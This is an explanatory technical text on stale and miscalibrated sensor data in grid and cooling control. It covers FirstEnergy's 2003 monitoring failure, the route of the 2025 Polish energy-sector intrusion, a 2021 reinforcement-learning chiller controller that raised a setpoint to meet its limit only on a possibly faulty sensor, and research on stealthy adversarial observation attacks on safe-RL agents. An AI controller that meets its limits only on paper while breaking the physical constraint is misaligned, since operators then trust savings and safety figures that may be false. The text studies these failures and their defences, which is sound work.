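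Control rooms also used different line ratings. FirstEnergy allowed the Sammis-Star line to carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of power flow), while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been 92 per cent of the limit at FirstEnergy and 112 per cent at the other three. At 15:56 PJM warned FirstEnergy that the line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. Its servers were down, but even with working screens its operators might have seen no overload under its own rating.

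### How a reading goes stale

Each substation has a remote terminal unit, a device that collects measurements and carries out commands. A central computer requests data from each unit at intervals ranging from a few seconds to several minutes. Engineers call this system supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Because of the intervals between requests, the values on the screen are slightly old even in normal operation, and they can become much older without looking any different.

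When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the pens on its paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. Two of the charts showed line loadings, including the loading on the Star-South Canton line. Someone mentioned "flatlining" in a recorded conversation at 15:01, but the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported that the charts had failed.

Many devices save bandwidth by reporting only when something changes. A device that stops working also stops reporting, and the computer treats the lack of reports as no change. The same problem occurred between companies when the Stuart-Atlanta line went out of service. Utilities posted outages to a shared database, but no rule set how quickly they had to do so, and some updated it only once a day. When MISO checked the database after its estimator failed, the line's owner had not yet posted the outage.

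When a link freezes, data keep arriving but the values stop changing. A computer between the substation and the control room may keep sending the last value it received, each time in a new message, so checking that messages are arriving won't detect the fault.

When a measurement fails, operators often phone a neighbouring control room for a replacement value and type it in. The chiller program described earlier filled its gaps with past readings. Unless a substitute value carries a quality flag, a label that records that it is a substitute, the next program treats it as a live measurement.

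If a quantity can change by at most R per minute and the last good reading y is A minutes old, the true value x satisfies

|x − y| ≤ R × A.

If a flow can rise by at most 5 megawatts a minute, it may have risen by up to 5 × 12 = 60 megawatts since a reading taken 12 minutes ago. If the limit is 1,000 megawatts and the screen shows 950, the true flow may be as high as 1,010. A reading of 950 guarantees that the flow is within the limit for (1,000 − 950)/5 = 10 minutes. A reading of 990 does so for only 2 minutes, so a plant that runs close to its limit needs fresher data than one that runs far from it.

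The bound assumes that the flow changes smoothly, as it does when demand rises on a hot afternoon. When a line switches off, its power moves to other lines at once. The loss of Hanna-Juniper raised the load on Star-South Canton from an estimated 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating. On a line rated at 1,000 megawatts, that is a jump of 380 megawatts. At 5 megawatts a minute, the same increase would take 76 minutes. The bound is therefore reliable only while the same lines stay in service, and a control system needs current data on line status to check that they have.

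### Time stamps, flags, heartbeats and a safe default

A time stamp shows a measurement's age A if the device adds the stamp when it takes the measurement. If the control room added the stamp on arrival, a value from a frozen link would look new every few seconds. The clocks also have to agree, since a substation clock that is ten minutes fast makes a measurement look ten minutes newer than it is.

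Quality flags have to pass through every calculation. If a program adds up the flows on five lines and one value is old, the total needs a flag too. Common grid protocols such as DNP3 and IEC 101 can carry these flags, but they help only if the receiving software reads them.

A heartbeat is a message that a device sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report, so that the control room can tell an unchanged reading from a failed link. Suppose a device reports a flow only when it has changed by 10 megawatts and sends a heartbeat every minute, and the control room declares the link dead after three minutes without one. If the flow changes by at most 5 megawatts a minute, the displayed flow can be off by at most 10 + 5 × 3 = 25 megawatts before the operator gets a warning.

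A heartbeat check has to pass through the part that may fail. At FirstEnergy, the restarted server was running, and the alarm program passed the diagnostics' test for whether it was running. A better check would have sent a harmless test event through the alarm program every minute, and a separate device on the operators' desk would have sounded if no alarm came out. The Task Force notes that engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's system lacked this function.

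When a reading becomes too old, the controller needs a safe default. At Taum Sauk, that would have been stopping the pumps. A grid operator has no equally harmless option, because disconnecting a line overloads others and disconnecting customers causes the harm the operator wants to prevent. A milder default is to replace the reading with its worst case, y + R × A, and reduce the flow while there is still time. Operators can also warn their neighbours and send people to the substations, as FirstEnergy began to do at 15:48. The industry's rules in 2003 already mentioned operating to the most conservative limit when conditions were unclear, but the Task Force found that they lacked specifics on procedures and training.

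If the age threshold is short, brief communication faults trigger costly action and staff have a reason to lengthen it, but a longer threshold means the margin has to cover more unseen change. The backup probes at Taum Sauk involved the same trade-off.

### Lost monitoring since 2003

Control rooms still lose the ability to monitor the grid fairly often. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) analysed 521 failures in energy management systems, the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid, from October 2013 to April 2019. That is about 93 a year, and the true number may be higher because reporting was voluntary. NERC (2021) found that the loss of SCADA had been the most common failure for two years running, although it judged that the systems were becoming more reliable.

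WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, counted nine events serious enough to categorise in the last quarter of 2025. Three were in category 1h, NERC's class for a significant loss of monitoring or control at a control centre. One quarter in one region is too little data to show a trend. The two cases in NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) are a SCADA failover, the kind of handover between computers that went wrong at FirstEnergy, and a loss of telecommunications that NERC traces to poor oversight of a contractor.

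The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security team, describes an attacker who deliberately cut off monitoring on 29 December 2025 in an attack on at least 30 wind and solar farms. The attacker entered through internet-facing firewalls that did not require a second login factor, then damaged the remote terminal units in the farms' substations. The attacker uploaded corrupted software to the most common type of unit, which made it restart endlessly. To delay repairs, the attacker also reset the converters that linked the substations to the grid companies and changed the converters' network addresses to unreachable ones.

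The grid companies lost communication with the farms and remote control of them, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska describes no falsified readings at these sites. The operators had no data from them, which is easier to notice than wrong data unless the screens keep showing the last value received. Poland's transmission operator reported no effect on grid stability, and analyses indicated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped producing. In two cases the attacker also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate faults, so those sites lost local protection as well as remote monitoring.

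CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in August that the same campaign had reached a second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. The attacker stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, and the steam turbine shut down. Operators restored the plant quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Maintenance was under way that morning, so plant staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake.

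The intruders reached the plant through part of the monitoring system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm's cellular router, through the private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites, to a plant controller that still had its default password. The network let any connected device contact any other, a common configuration in Poland at the time. CERT Polska recommends blocking such connections unless they are needed, and treating a private network as no safer than the internet if the plant's operator cannot inspect it.

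## A chiller plant run by reinforcement learning, 2021: a temperature limit met on a sensor out of calibration

In 2021 a reinforcement learning program ran the cooling plants at two sites on alternate days. DeepMind and Google built the program in partnership with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. Luo and colleagues report that during the tests, the thermometer used for the 45-degree limit read 45 while another read 47. The researchers call the program's behaviour a correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it may well have been one. But if the other thermometer was accurate, the program was running the plant 2 degrees over its limit.

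### Two sites on alternate days

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through a building, where it absorbs heat from the air. The chillers pass this heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release it. Operators normally run such a plant with the sequence of operations, a fixed set of rules that specifies which machines to switch on and which setpoint, or target value, each should hold.

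The first site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings. The second was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. The learning program and Trane's rules alternated daily, so both ran in similar weather and under similar weekly patterns of use. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller still affected the plant. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

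The learning program used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules before the tests, so they were a reasonable baseline. The program saved some of this energy by running the cooling towers harder, which used more power at the towers but saved more at the chillers. It did best in cool weather and at low demand. Near full capacity, there are fewer ways to run the machines.

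Luo and colleagues also report that the program kept the occupants as comfortable as the rules did. Their evidence is that it met the building managers' limits about as often. Those limits apply to sensor readings, so a sensor that read low would have made the comfort result look better too.

### How the program chose its settings

Every five minutes the program received 50 measurements, which the engineers had selected from 176, and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature setpoint of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. It could always obey the 59 constraints on the settings, because it picked them. Another 24 constraints applied to future readings, such as the highest supply temperature over the next 15 minutes, and the program had to predict the effect of each choice to obey them.

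The program began by generating up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the 59 constraints. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings. The program discarded a combination if, for any upper limit u,

μ + σ > u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they disagree. With a limit of 45, a predicted reading of 44.7 passes if σ is 0.2 and fails if σ is 0.4.

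The program usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with an allowance for disagreement between the networks' predictions. In 5 per cent of decisions, it instead tried a promising option for which those predictions disagreed, to gather new data. Engineers wrote separate rules for the number of chillers, because switching one on or off affects the plant for hours.

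The engineers retrained the networks every day, using only data from days when the program ran the plant. The old rules had repeated the same settings so often that networks trained on their data tended to ignore the settings. The networks therefore learned from the program's own trials how a chiller setpoint affects the supply reading.

The building's control system returned to the old rules if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if no permitted combination was left. Someone at Trane then had to switch the program back on by hand. This fallback protected the plant from bad predictions, but it depended on the same sensors as the program.

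### A limit of 45 and a setpoint of 47

Each chiller holds its setpoint using a sensor at its outlet. The chillers feed a common pipe, where a supply sensor measures the temperature of the water going to the building. The 45-degree limit applied to the supply sensor's reading. When only one chiller runs, the same water passes both sensors, so their readings should be almost the same.

In the case Luo and colleagues describe, the chiller's sensor read 2 degrees higher than the supply sensor. A chiller with a setpoint of 45 therefore produced a supply reading of 43. The networks learned this offset from the data, and the program set the chiller to 47, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45.

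Warmer water reduces the chiller's work. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), which simulates small heating and cooling plants, estimates that chiller efficiency rises by roughly 3 per cent per kelvin. Raising the supply sensor's reading from 43 to 45°F, a change of 1.1 kelvin, would therefore improve efficiency by a little over 3 per cent. Warmer water does not always save energy overall, because it has to flow faster to remove the same heat. In the simulated plant, the pump reached full speed at about 8°C (46°F), and above that temperature the fans also had to work harder. Where warmer water does save energy overall, a program that minimises energy will raise the temperature until it reaches the limit.

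The estimate of the actual water temperature depends on which sensor was right. The table does not include any real temperature difference between the two places in the pipe.

| Assumption | Water at the setpoint of 45 | Water at the setpoint of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The supply sensor was right and the chiller's sensor read 2 degrees high | 43 | 45, exactly at the limit |
| The chiller's sensor was right and the supply sensor read 2 degrees low | 45 | 47, 2 degrees over |
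| The chiller's sensor read 1 degree high and the supply sensor 1 degree low | 44 | 46, 1 degree over |

The gap between the two sensors' readings gives only the difference between their errors. If the supply sensor read 3 degrees low and the chiller's sensor read 1 degree low, the gap would still be 2 degrees, and the water would be at 48.

The setpoint of 45 kept the water within the physical limit in every row of the table, but 47 did so only if the supply sensor was right. The disagreement between the sensors had acted as an unplanned safety margin until the program removed it. The sunken staff gauge at Taum Sauk had provided a similar margin until new instruments corrected the error.

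The choice of setpoint also affects the measured savings. If the old rules held the chiller at 45 degrees on the days they ran it, they delivered water 2 degrees colder than the program did, and some of the program's savings came from that difference. If the chiller's sensor was right, that part of the savings came from breaking the limit. Luo and colleagues do not report how much of the savings came from this behaviour.

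### Which thermometer was wrong

Luo and colleagues write that the program found a way to "correct for the fact that certain sensors fell out of calibration". There are good reasons to believe this, although the published account gives no independent measurement of the water. The building managers had attached the limit to the supply sensor, presumably because it measures the water that the building receives. The team also worked closely with Trane and the managers, who knew the equipment. Plant records show that the readings of the chillers' sensors once jumped when technicians calibrated them, so chiller sensors did go wrong, but this does not establish which sensor was at fault in the 45-degree case.

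A technician could easily make this measurement by holding the chiller at 47 and putting a recently calibrated thermometer into the pipe beside the supply sensor. If the thermometer showed 45, the program had made a real correction, and if it showed 47, the program had broken the limit. A maintenance record could also show later whether the supply sensor had been reading low, since its reading would have risen by 2 degrees when someone recalibrated it.

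The program's own data could not show which sensor was wrong. Two plants in different conditions could both send it a reading of 45 degrees from the supply sensor and 47 from the chiller's sensor. In one, the water is at 45, the supply sensor is exact and the chiller's sensor reads 2 degrees high. In the other, the water is at 47, the supply sensor reads 2 degrees low and the chiller's sensor is exact. The networks learn by comparing their predictions with the later supply reading, so a prediction of 45 counts as perfect in both plants.

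Energy use gives a weak indication of the true temperature, because the chiller in the second plant would need about 3 per cent less electricity. To use this, the program would need a reliable figure for how much electricity the chiller should use at 45 degrees, but it had learned the relation between temperature and energy use from the disputed readings. Chiller efficiency also falls over months as dirt and scale build up, and recovers after cleaning. These changes could easily hide a difference of 3 per cent.

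The other chillers' readings give a better clue. One of the plants had three chillers, and each can run alone for a while. If one chiller reads 2 degrees above the supply sensor and the other two match the supply sensor, the first chiller's sensor is probably faulty. If all three read 2 degrees high, the supply sensor is more likely to be at fault. This isn't proof, because the same pattern would appear if a technician had calibrated all three chillers against the same bad thermometer. The program's objective was to save energy while the supply reading stayed within the limit, so it did not reward making this comparison.

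### What ten networks can disagree about

The program's safety margin was the disagreement σ among its ten networks. All ten had the same design and trained on the same readings, differing only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. Such networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the margin grows when the program considers settings it has rarely tried.

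A bias in the sensor has no such effect. If x is the true future temperature, e the sensor's error and nᵢ the individual error of network i, then the prediction of that network is

x + e + nᵢ.

The average of the ten predictions contains e in full. But subtracting one network's prediction from another's cancels e, so σ depends only on the individual errors nᵢ.

Suppose a setting would bring the water to 46.5 degrees and the supply sensor reads 2 degrees low. The networks predict readings around 44.5, with a spread of perhaps 0.1. The filter adds the spread to the prediction, compares 44.6 with the limit of 45, and lets the setting through. The spread would have to exceed 0.5 to stop it, and there is no reason for it to be that large. Training on more of the same readings makes this worse in one respect, because the networks' individual errors shrink and the margin shrinks with them, while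 the bias stays at 2 degrees.

Ten networks would reveal a sensor's bias only if some of them were trained on a different sensor. If five trained on the supply sensor and five on the chiller's sensor, the first group would predict 45 degrees and the second 47 for the same water. The standard deviation of the ten predictions would then be about 1 degree, and the filter would reject the setting. The method fails if both sensors have the same error.

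Recalibrating a sensor can make the networks' predictions wrong. Suppose the chiller's sensor read 2 degrees high and technicians repair it. A setpoint of 47 now produces water at 47, but the networks have learned that it produces a reading of 45. After 60 days of old data and one day of new data, networks that cannot distinguish the two periods would predict roughly the average, 45 + 2/61 = 45.03. A setpoint of 46.9 would have a predicted reading of 44.93 and might pass the filter, although the water would be nearly 2 degrees too warm. All ten networks would make the same error. The supply sensor is accurate in this case, so its reading would rise past 45 and the control system could return to the old rules.

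### Stuck, jumping and missing sensors

Calibration was one of several sensor problems at the two sites. Before the tests, the team found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck at one reading in the records. The team recalculated some values from other measurements and left the rest out of the training data. The checklist from the first site made the same work much quicker at the second.

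Similar faults occurred while the program was in control. Automatic checks caught many of them, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings, which can be out of date. Other faults became apparent only when staff watched the program's behaviour closely, or after the control system had switched the program off.

A stuck sensor is dangerous when the program keeps learning. If the supply sensor sticks at 43 and nobody notices, the daily retraining will use data in which the reading is 43 whatever the chillers do. The networks will learn to predict 43 for every setting. Because their predictions will be almost identical, σ will be close to zero, and the filter will pass every setting, whatever the actual water temperature.

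Simple tests can find a sensor stuck at one reading, because the temperature of flowing water always varies slightly. For example, software can raise an alarm if a reading has not changed for an hour or does not respond to a new setpoint. But neither test would catch a sensor that reads 2 degrees low, because its readings still rise and fall with the water temperature.

### Why a search tends to find sensors that read low

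Sensor errors that average out across a building may not average out for a controller that chooses between sensors. Suppose a building has ten zones, each with its own thermometer, and every zone is at 74 degrees. The thermometers have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A controller choosing a zone where it can safely reduce cooling will pick the one with the lowest reading. Because all the zones are at the same temperature, this is the zone whose thermometer has the most negative error.

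The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected error in the chosen zone is therefore

−1.54 × 0.5 = −0.77 degrees.

If the controller lets that zone warm up until its thermometer reads 75, the zone will on average be at 75.77. The chance that the chosen thermometer reads low is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Adding sensors of the same quality makes the expected error larger if the controller can choose among them. The expected error is −0.42 degrees with three thermometers and −1.25 with a hundred.

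Real differences between the zones weaken the effect, because the zone with the lowest reading may then actually be the coolest. If the true temperatures also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the expected error of the chosen zone shrinks to about −0.54 degrees, and with a standard deviation of 1 degree it shrinks to about −0.34. The effect is therefore strongest in a well-run building, where the zones differ little.

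These figures are illustrative and do not come from the 2021 tests. But the program in those tests searched about 100,000 combinations of settings for the permitted one that used the least energy, and it could set each chiller's temperature separately, so its search could have favoured faulty sensors in the same way.

### Calibration and wider margins

The cheapest remedy is to compare sensors that should agree. Luo and colleagues plotted the temperature at a chiller's outlet against the supply temperature for periods when only that chiller was running. If both sensors are accurate, the points should lie close to the line where the readings are equal, and a steady distance from that line indicates an error in one of the sensors. Software could repeat this comparison every week and alert a technician when the distance exceeds, say, half a degree. The technician would then use a reference thermometer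 to find out which sensor to correct.

Until then, the plant can apply the limit to both the supply sensor and the chiller's sensor. If neither reading may exceed 45, the program cannot choose a setpoint of 47. The water then stays within the physical limit unless both sensors read low. The 2021 system would have needed no new algorithm for this, because the engineers could already write constraints on the settings. A rule that no chiller setpoint may exceed 45 would have been enough. If the supply sensor was right after all, the water would be 2 degrees colder than necessary.

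A plant can also add an allowance for sensor error to the filter. The condition for keeping a setting becomes

μ + σ + m ≤ u,

where m is the largest amount by which the sensor is likely to read low. The networks supply σ, but m has to come from calibration records or a comparison with a better instrument. With m = 2, the supply reading may not exceed about 43, and the program would set the chiller back to 45. At roughly 3 per cent of chiller electricity, that margin would cost a noticeable part of a 9 or 13 per cent saving, so a plant has good reason to pay for calibration and make m smaller.

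The allowance also has to reflect how the controller uses its sensors. For a single thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, an allowance of 0.82 degrees covers the error 95 per cent of the time. For the thermometer with the lowest reading among ten equally warm zones, the same protection requires 1.28 degrees. An engineer who bases the allowance on the data-sheet accuracy of one sensor will therefore set it too small for a controller that chooses which sensor to use.

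### Building the error into the control rule

Control barrier functions, the filters that slow a system down as it nears its limit, can account for sensor error when calculating each action. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) introduced the version for erroneous measurements in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They start from the principle that the controller should take only actions that are safe for every true state that could have produced the measurement. If the thermometer reads y and the error is at most ε, the water may be as warm as y + ε, and the controller has to act as if it is.

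In the simple model of the cooling plant, the robust version lowers the permitted rate of warming from k(45 − y) to

k(45 − y − ε).

With ε = 2, warming has to stop at a reading of 43, so even if the sensor reads 2 degrees low, the water goes no higher than 45. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Dean and colleagues' general condition has further terms, one of which grows with the size of the control action. This term is needed when the same action has different effects in different states, because uncertainty about the state then also makes the action's effect uncertain.

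Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a Segway that had to stay behind a line 2 metres from its starting point. In their simulation, the estimated position was always 0.4 metres short of the true one. Under the ordinary controller, the estimate stayed behind the line, but the Segway crossed it after 3 seconds. The same thing happened on the real machine, with its camera, after 6.7 seconds. With an allowance of 0.4 metres, both the estimate and the machine stayed behind the line.

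The researchers got the figure of 0.4 metres by comparing the camera with a motion-capture system, whose measurements they treated as correct. They could not have got it from the camera alone. In a chiller plant, the technician would have to compare the temperature sensor with a reference thermometer in the same way.

A robust controller can become nearly useless if it allows for too much measurement error. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor and gave it false position estimates that always placed it closer to the middle than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed at an error of 0.1. Their own method kept the robot inside the corridor, but at its most cautious setting, with the same error, the robot stayed near the middle instead of following its route. Raising the caution further can make the controller react sharply to small changes in its estimates and tolerate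 less error than before.

These methods also need equations for how the plant responds to each action, and Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid building a detailed physical model of every building. Adding m to the existing filter would be simpler for a plant like theirs, but it would not provide the mathematical guarantee that a barrier function does.

### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

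Learned cooling controllers have remained mostly a research subject. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that brittleness, the need for large amounts of data and reliance on accurate simulators still limit the successes of reinforcement learning in general. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 28 studies of control methods for data centres. Of these, 18 had tested their method only in simulation, and 5 had reached physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are approximate because the reviewers classified the studies from their abstracts, without a second person checking. A simulated controller receives the exact temperature unless researchers deliberately add an error, so simulations can easily miss calibration problems.

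A 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, cited in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre with a controller trained on recorded data. But *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes such use at production scale as in its early stages.

Better control may also save little where the existing rules are good. In one of the simulated plants in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, the agent chose the temperature of the water going to the chillers' condensers and the number of chillers to run. It learned almost the same strategy as the usual rule, and even an exhaustive search every hour could improve on a well-tuned rule by only 1.3 per cent. A supply sensor that reads 2 degrees low could cut chiller electricity by more than that by letting the water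 get warmer. An operator of such a plant who sees a learned controller save 3 per cent should check the thermometers before attributing the saving to the algorithm.

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learning controller adjust the thermostat of a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. The occupants could notice if the temperature was wrong. The researchers assumed that the controller could observe the state of the house perfectly, which excludes sensor error. They list mismatches between the modelled and true state among the method's difficulties, but they set out to study comfort and data requirements, not sensor faults.

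The controller used an estimated 20.9 per cent less energy than a constant setpoint (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3 per cent). A conventional method that plans ahead with a model of the house saved 18.1 per cent and kept the occupants acceptably comfortable. The learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Their reports were an independent check on the temperature, because people can feel a cold room whatever the thermostat reads. The 2021 plants lacked this check, because nobody could feel whether the water in the supply pipe was at 45 degrees or 47.

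## Safe reinforcement learning agents tested with false observations

Researchers can feed an agent false readings in a simulator and count how often it breaks the physical limit, because the simulator holds the true state. No such count is possible for the chiller plant. Liu and colleagues ran such tests in 2022 with small simulated robots, and most later experiments follow their design.

### False readings in an unchanged world

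At each step of the simulation, the agent chooses its action from a false observation, but the robot moves from its true position, and the simulator calculates the reward and the cost from what actually happened. No number in the observation may be off by more than a bound ε. Without this bound the test would be trivial, because arbitrary numbers would give the agent no information about its true state.

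Liu and colleagues measure an error in two ways. Its effectiveness is the constraint cost it adds:

effectiveness = cost with false observations − cost with true ones.

An error's stealth is measured by the change it causes in the reward. Liu and colleagues call an error stealthy if the reward stays level or rises, because operators usually watch for poor performance. The operator of a self-driving car will investigate if it arrives late, but probably not if it arrives early. They concede that under a stricter definition, a rise in reward would also be suspicious.

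### Why more reward can mean a broken limit

Suppose a robot earns one point per metre and may not exceed 10 metres per second. If its speedometer reads 1 metre per second too low, the robot holds the reading at 10 but travels at 11, so it earns 10 per cent more and breaks the limit at every step. If the speedometer reads 1 metre per second too high, the robot travels at 9, earns 10 per cent less and stays within the limit. Anyone who monitors only the reward will mistake the dangerous fault for better performance and investigate only the harmless one.

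A constrained agent gives up some reward for safety by staying within a cost budget. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within that budget. Every tempting policy must exceed the budget, because no policy within the budget can earn more than the best one. So if an observation error raises an agent's reward above that of the best permitted policy, the agent is breaking the constraint, whatever caused the error.

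Mixing two policies shows why the best permitted policy uses its whole budget. Suppose the cost budget is 5, a cautious policy has an average reward of 500 and a cost of 2, and a reckless policy has an average reward of 600 and a cost of 50. An agent that follows the reckless policy in one episode out of 16 and the cautious policy in the rest has an average cost of exactly 5 and an average reward of 506.25, which is 6.25 more than the cautious policy alone.

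Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage from a single false observation. The expected cost rises by at most

2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ)),

where L measures how sharply the agent's choice of action changes with the observation, C is the largest cost of one step, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in the next step, and γ is the discount factor. A smoother policy and a smaller error both help. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, though, the formula allows an increase of 9.9 when p is zero and 10 when p is one. It is too loose to tell an engineer how much margin to leave.

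### Six tasks with simulated robots

The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, the robot earned reward for moving fast towards a distant target and incurred a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit and 1 for each step outside two boundaries. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for following a circle, but part of the circle lay outside the permitted region. The cost budget was 5 per episode. The error bound was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots, in the units of the simulator's observations.

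Two search programs looked for the worst false observation within the bound. One maximised the agent's expected cost and the other its expected reward. Both used neural networks that estimate the long-term effect of an action. The table shows results for the reward-maximising errors, averaged over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. The hardened agents in the last two columns had trained against errors of this kind.

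| Task (steps per episode) | Ordinary agent, true observations: reward / cost | Ordinary agent, false observations: reward / cost | Hardened agent, true observations: reward | Hardened agent, false observations: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (200) | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run (100) | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run (200) | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
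| Car-Circle (300) | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle (300) | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle (300) | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 81 | 123 | 3.0 |

In Car-Run, the reward rose by 11 per cent while the cost rose from almost zero to 184. The agent's average cost had been well below its budget before the error, but that margin did not protect it. The errors were stealthy in four of the six tasks. In the other two, an operator would notice the fall in reward, which was a third in Car-Circle and more than four-fifths in Drone-Circle.

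Errors chosen to lower the reward caused little or no violation of the safety constraint. In Car-Run, they cut the reward from 561 to 497, but the cost stayed at zero. In the three other tasks with this test, the cost did not exceed 1.2. Robustness tests that measure only lost performance can therefore miss the errors that matter for safety.

For ordinary sensor faults, the results with random noise are more informative. Random noise within the same bounds pushed four of the six ordinary agents over their cost budget, with costs of 17 in Car-Run, 21 in Drone-Run, 30 in Car-Circle and 14 in Drone-Circle. Both ant agents stayed within budget. An agent that looks safe in a simulator with perfect sensors may therefore exceed its budget when its sensors are imprecise.

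Liu and colleagues found the same weakness with three other training algorithms. Agents trained with each one kept the limit when their observations were true and broke it when the observations were false.

### What adversarial training recovered

In adversarial training, the search program alters the agent's observations while the agent collects experience. The error bound starts small and grows to its full size so that the agent can learn the task first. The agent learns that holding its reading at the limit leads to violations of the physical limit, so it keeps a greater distance.

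The hardened agents kept the cost within the budget in five of the six tasks in the table. Against the cost-maximising program, the same agents slightly exceeded the budget in two tasks, with costs of 6.8 in Drone-Circle and 5.7 in Ant-Circle. Hardening reduced the reward with true observations by between 11 and 49 per cent. It adds a safety margin like the usual kind, except that training determines its size.

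Training with random noise reduces agents' reward much less, by under 4 per cent in five of the six tasks. Agents trained this way also kept within the budget under random noise in five of the six. The training didn't help in Car-Run against the reward-maximising program, where the cost was again 184. It may be enough if the only concern is imprecise instruments, but it won't stop an attacker.

In theory, an agent that stays within its budget under the most damaging error within the bound is safe under every other error within it. The experiments do not show that the hardened agents meet this standard, because the search programs find the worst error only approximately. For the ordinary ant in the Run task, the program meant to maximise cost reached a cost of 66, while the one that maximised reward reached 121. The hardened agents' costs were therefore measured only under particular attacks,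 and a better search might find higher ones.

A different defence penalises an agent during training if its action changes much when its observation changes slightly. Liu and colleagues found it inadequate, with a cost of 123 in Ant-Run under the reward-maximising errors. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite ranking when the attacker cannot inspect the controller's internals. In that setting, the penalty helped and adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The choice of defence seems to depend on the attack, which makes it hard for an engineer to choose one without knowing what errors to expect.

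### Errors that build up over time

The errors so far could jump from one step to the next. A drifting sensor changes gradually, and an agent hardened against jumps may not cope with it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested errors that depend on earlier ones. If pₜ is the error at step t, its change from the previous step may not exceed a limit that itself grows:

|pₜ − pₜ₋₁| ≤ εₜ, with εₜ = εₜ₋₁ + α|pₜ₋₁|.

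The constant α lies between 0 and 1. A larger error at one step allows a larger change at the next, so the error can start small and grow. The attack program used this to raise the cost and lower the reward at the same time.

In a Run task with a rolling ball, an agent trained with Liu and colleagues' robust method had a cost of 4.6 under the cost-maximising attack it had trained against. Its cost was 29.3 under errors that built up, compared with 241.5 for an ordinary agent. Xu and colleagues then trained agents with a network that estimates the worst future cost if the observations at every later step may be wrong, and required that cost to stay within the budget. They also limited how predictable the sequence of rewards was, so that an attacker would find it harder to learn from. Their agent had a cost of 1.6.

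The new method had a large advantage only with the ball. With a car in the Circle task, the costs under growing errors were 2.4 for the new method, 2.8 for the older one and 2.7 for an agent with no hardening. Training against gradual errors did not fully protect the new agents against the sudden errors of the older cost-maximising attack. Under that attack, they had higher costs than the older agents in all four tasks, for example 15.6 compared with 8.6 with the ball in the Circle task.

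Real drift is milder than the errors in this test in that its direction isn't chosen to do the most harm. But it can continue for months, while the test errors were limited to one short episode and a fixed bound.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof about all errors up to a certain size, whereas a test only shows that particular errors did no harm. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) gives such a proof for simulated cars that drive by camera image. The agent consists of a network that estimates the positions of other vehicles from the image and a policy that acts on the estimate. A state is unsafe if the car has crashed or come within one unit of distance of another vehicle, based on the true positions in the simulator.

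The program starts from a known state and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. For a given error size ε, it calculates which positions the first network could report if every pixel were off by up to ε, and then which actions the policy might take in response. It simulates each of those actions and repeats the calculation at the next step, building a tree that covers everything an attacker could cause. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it tries a larger ε. The largest value that passes is the certificate. The true tolerance may be higher, because the calculation may include actions that no real error could trigger.

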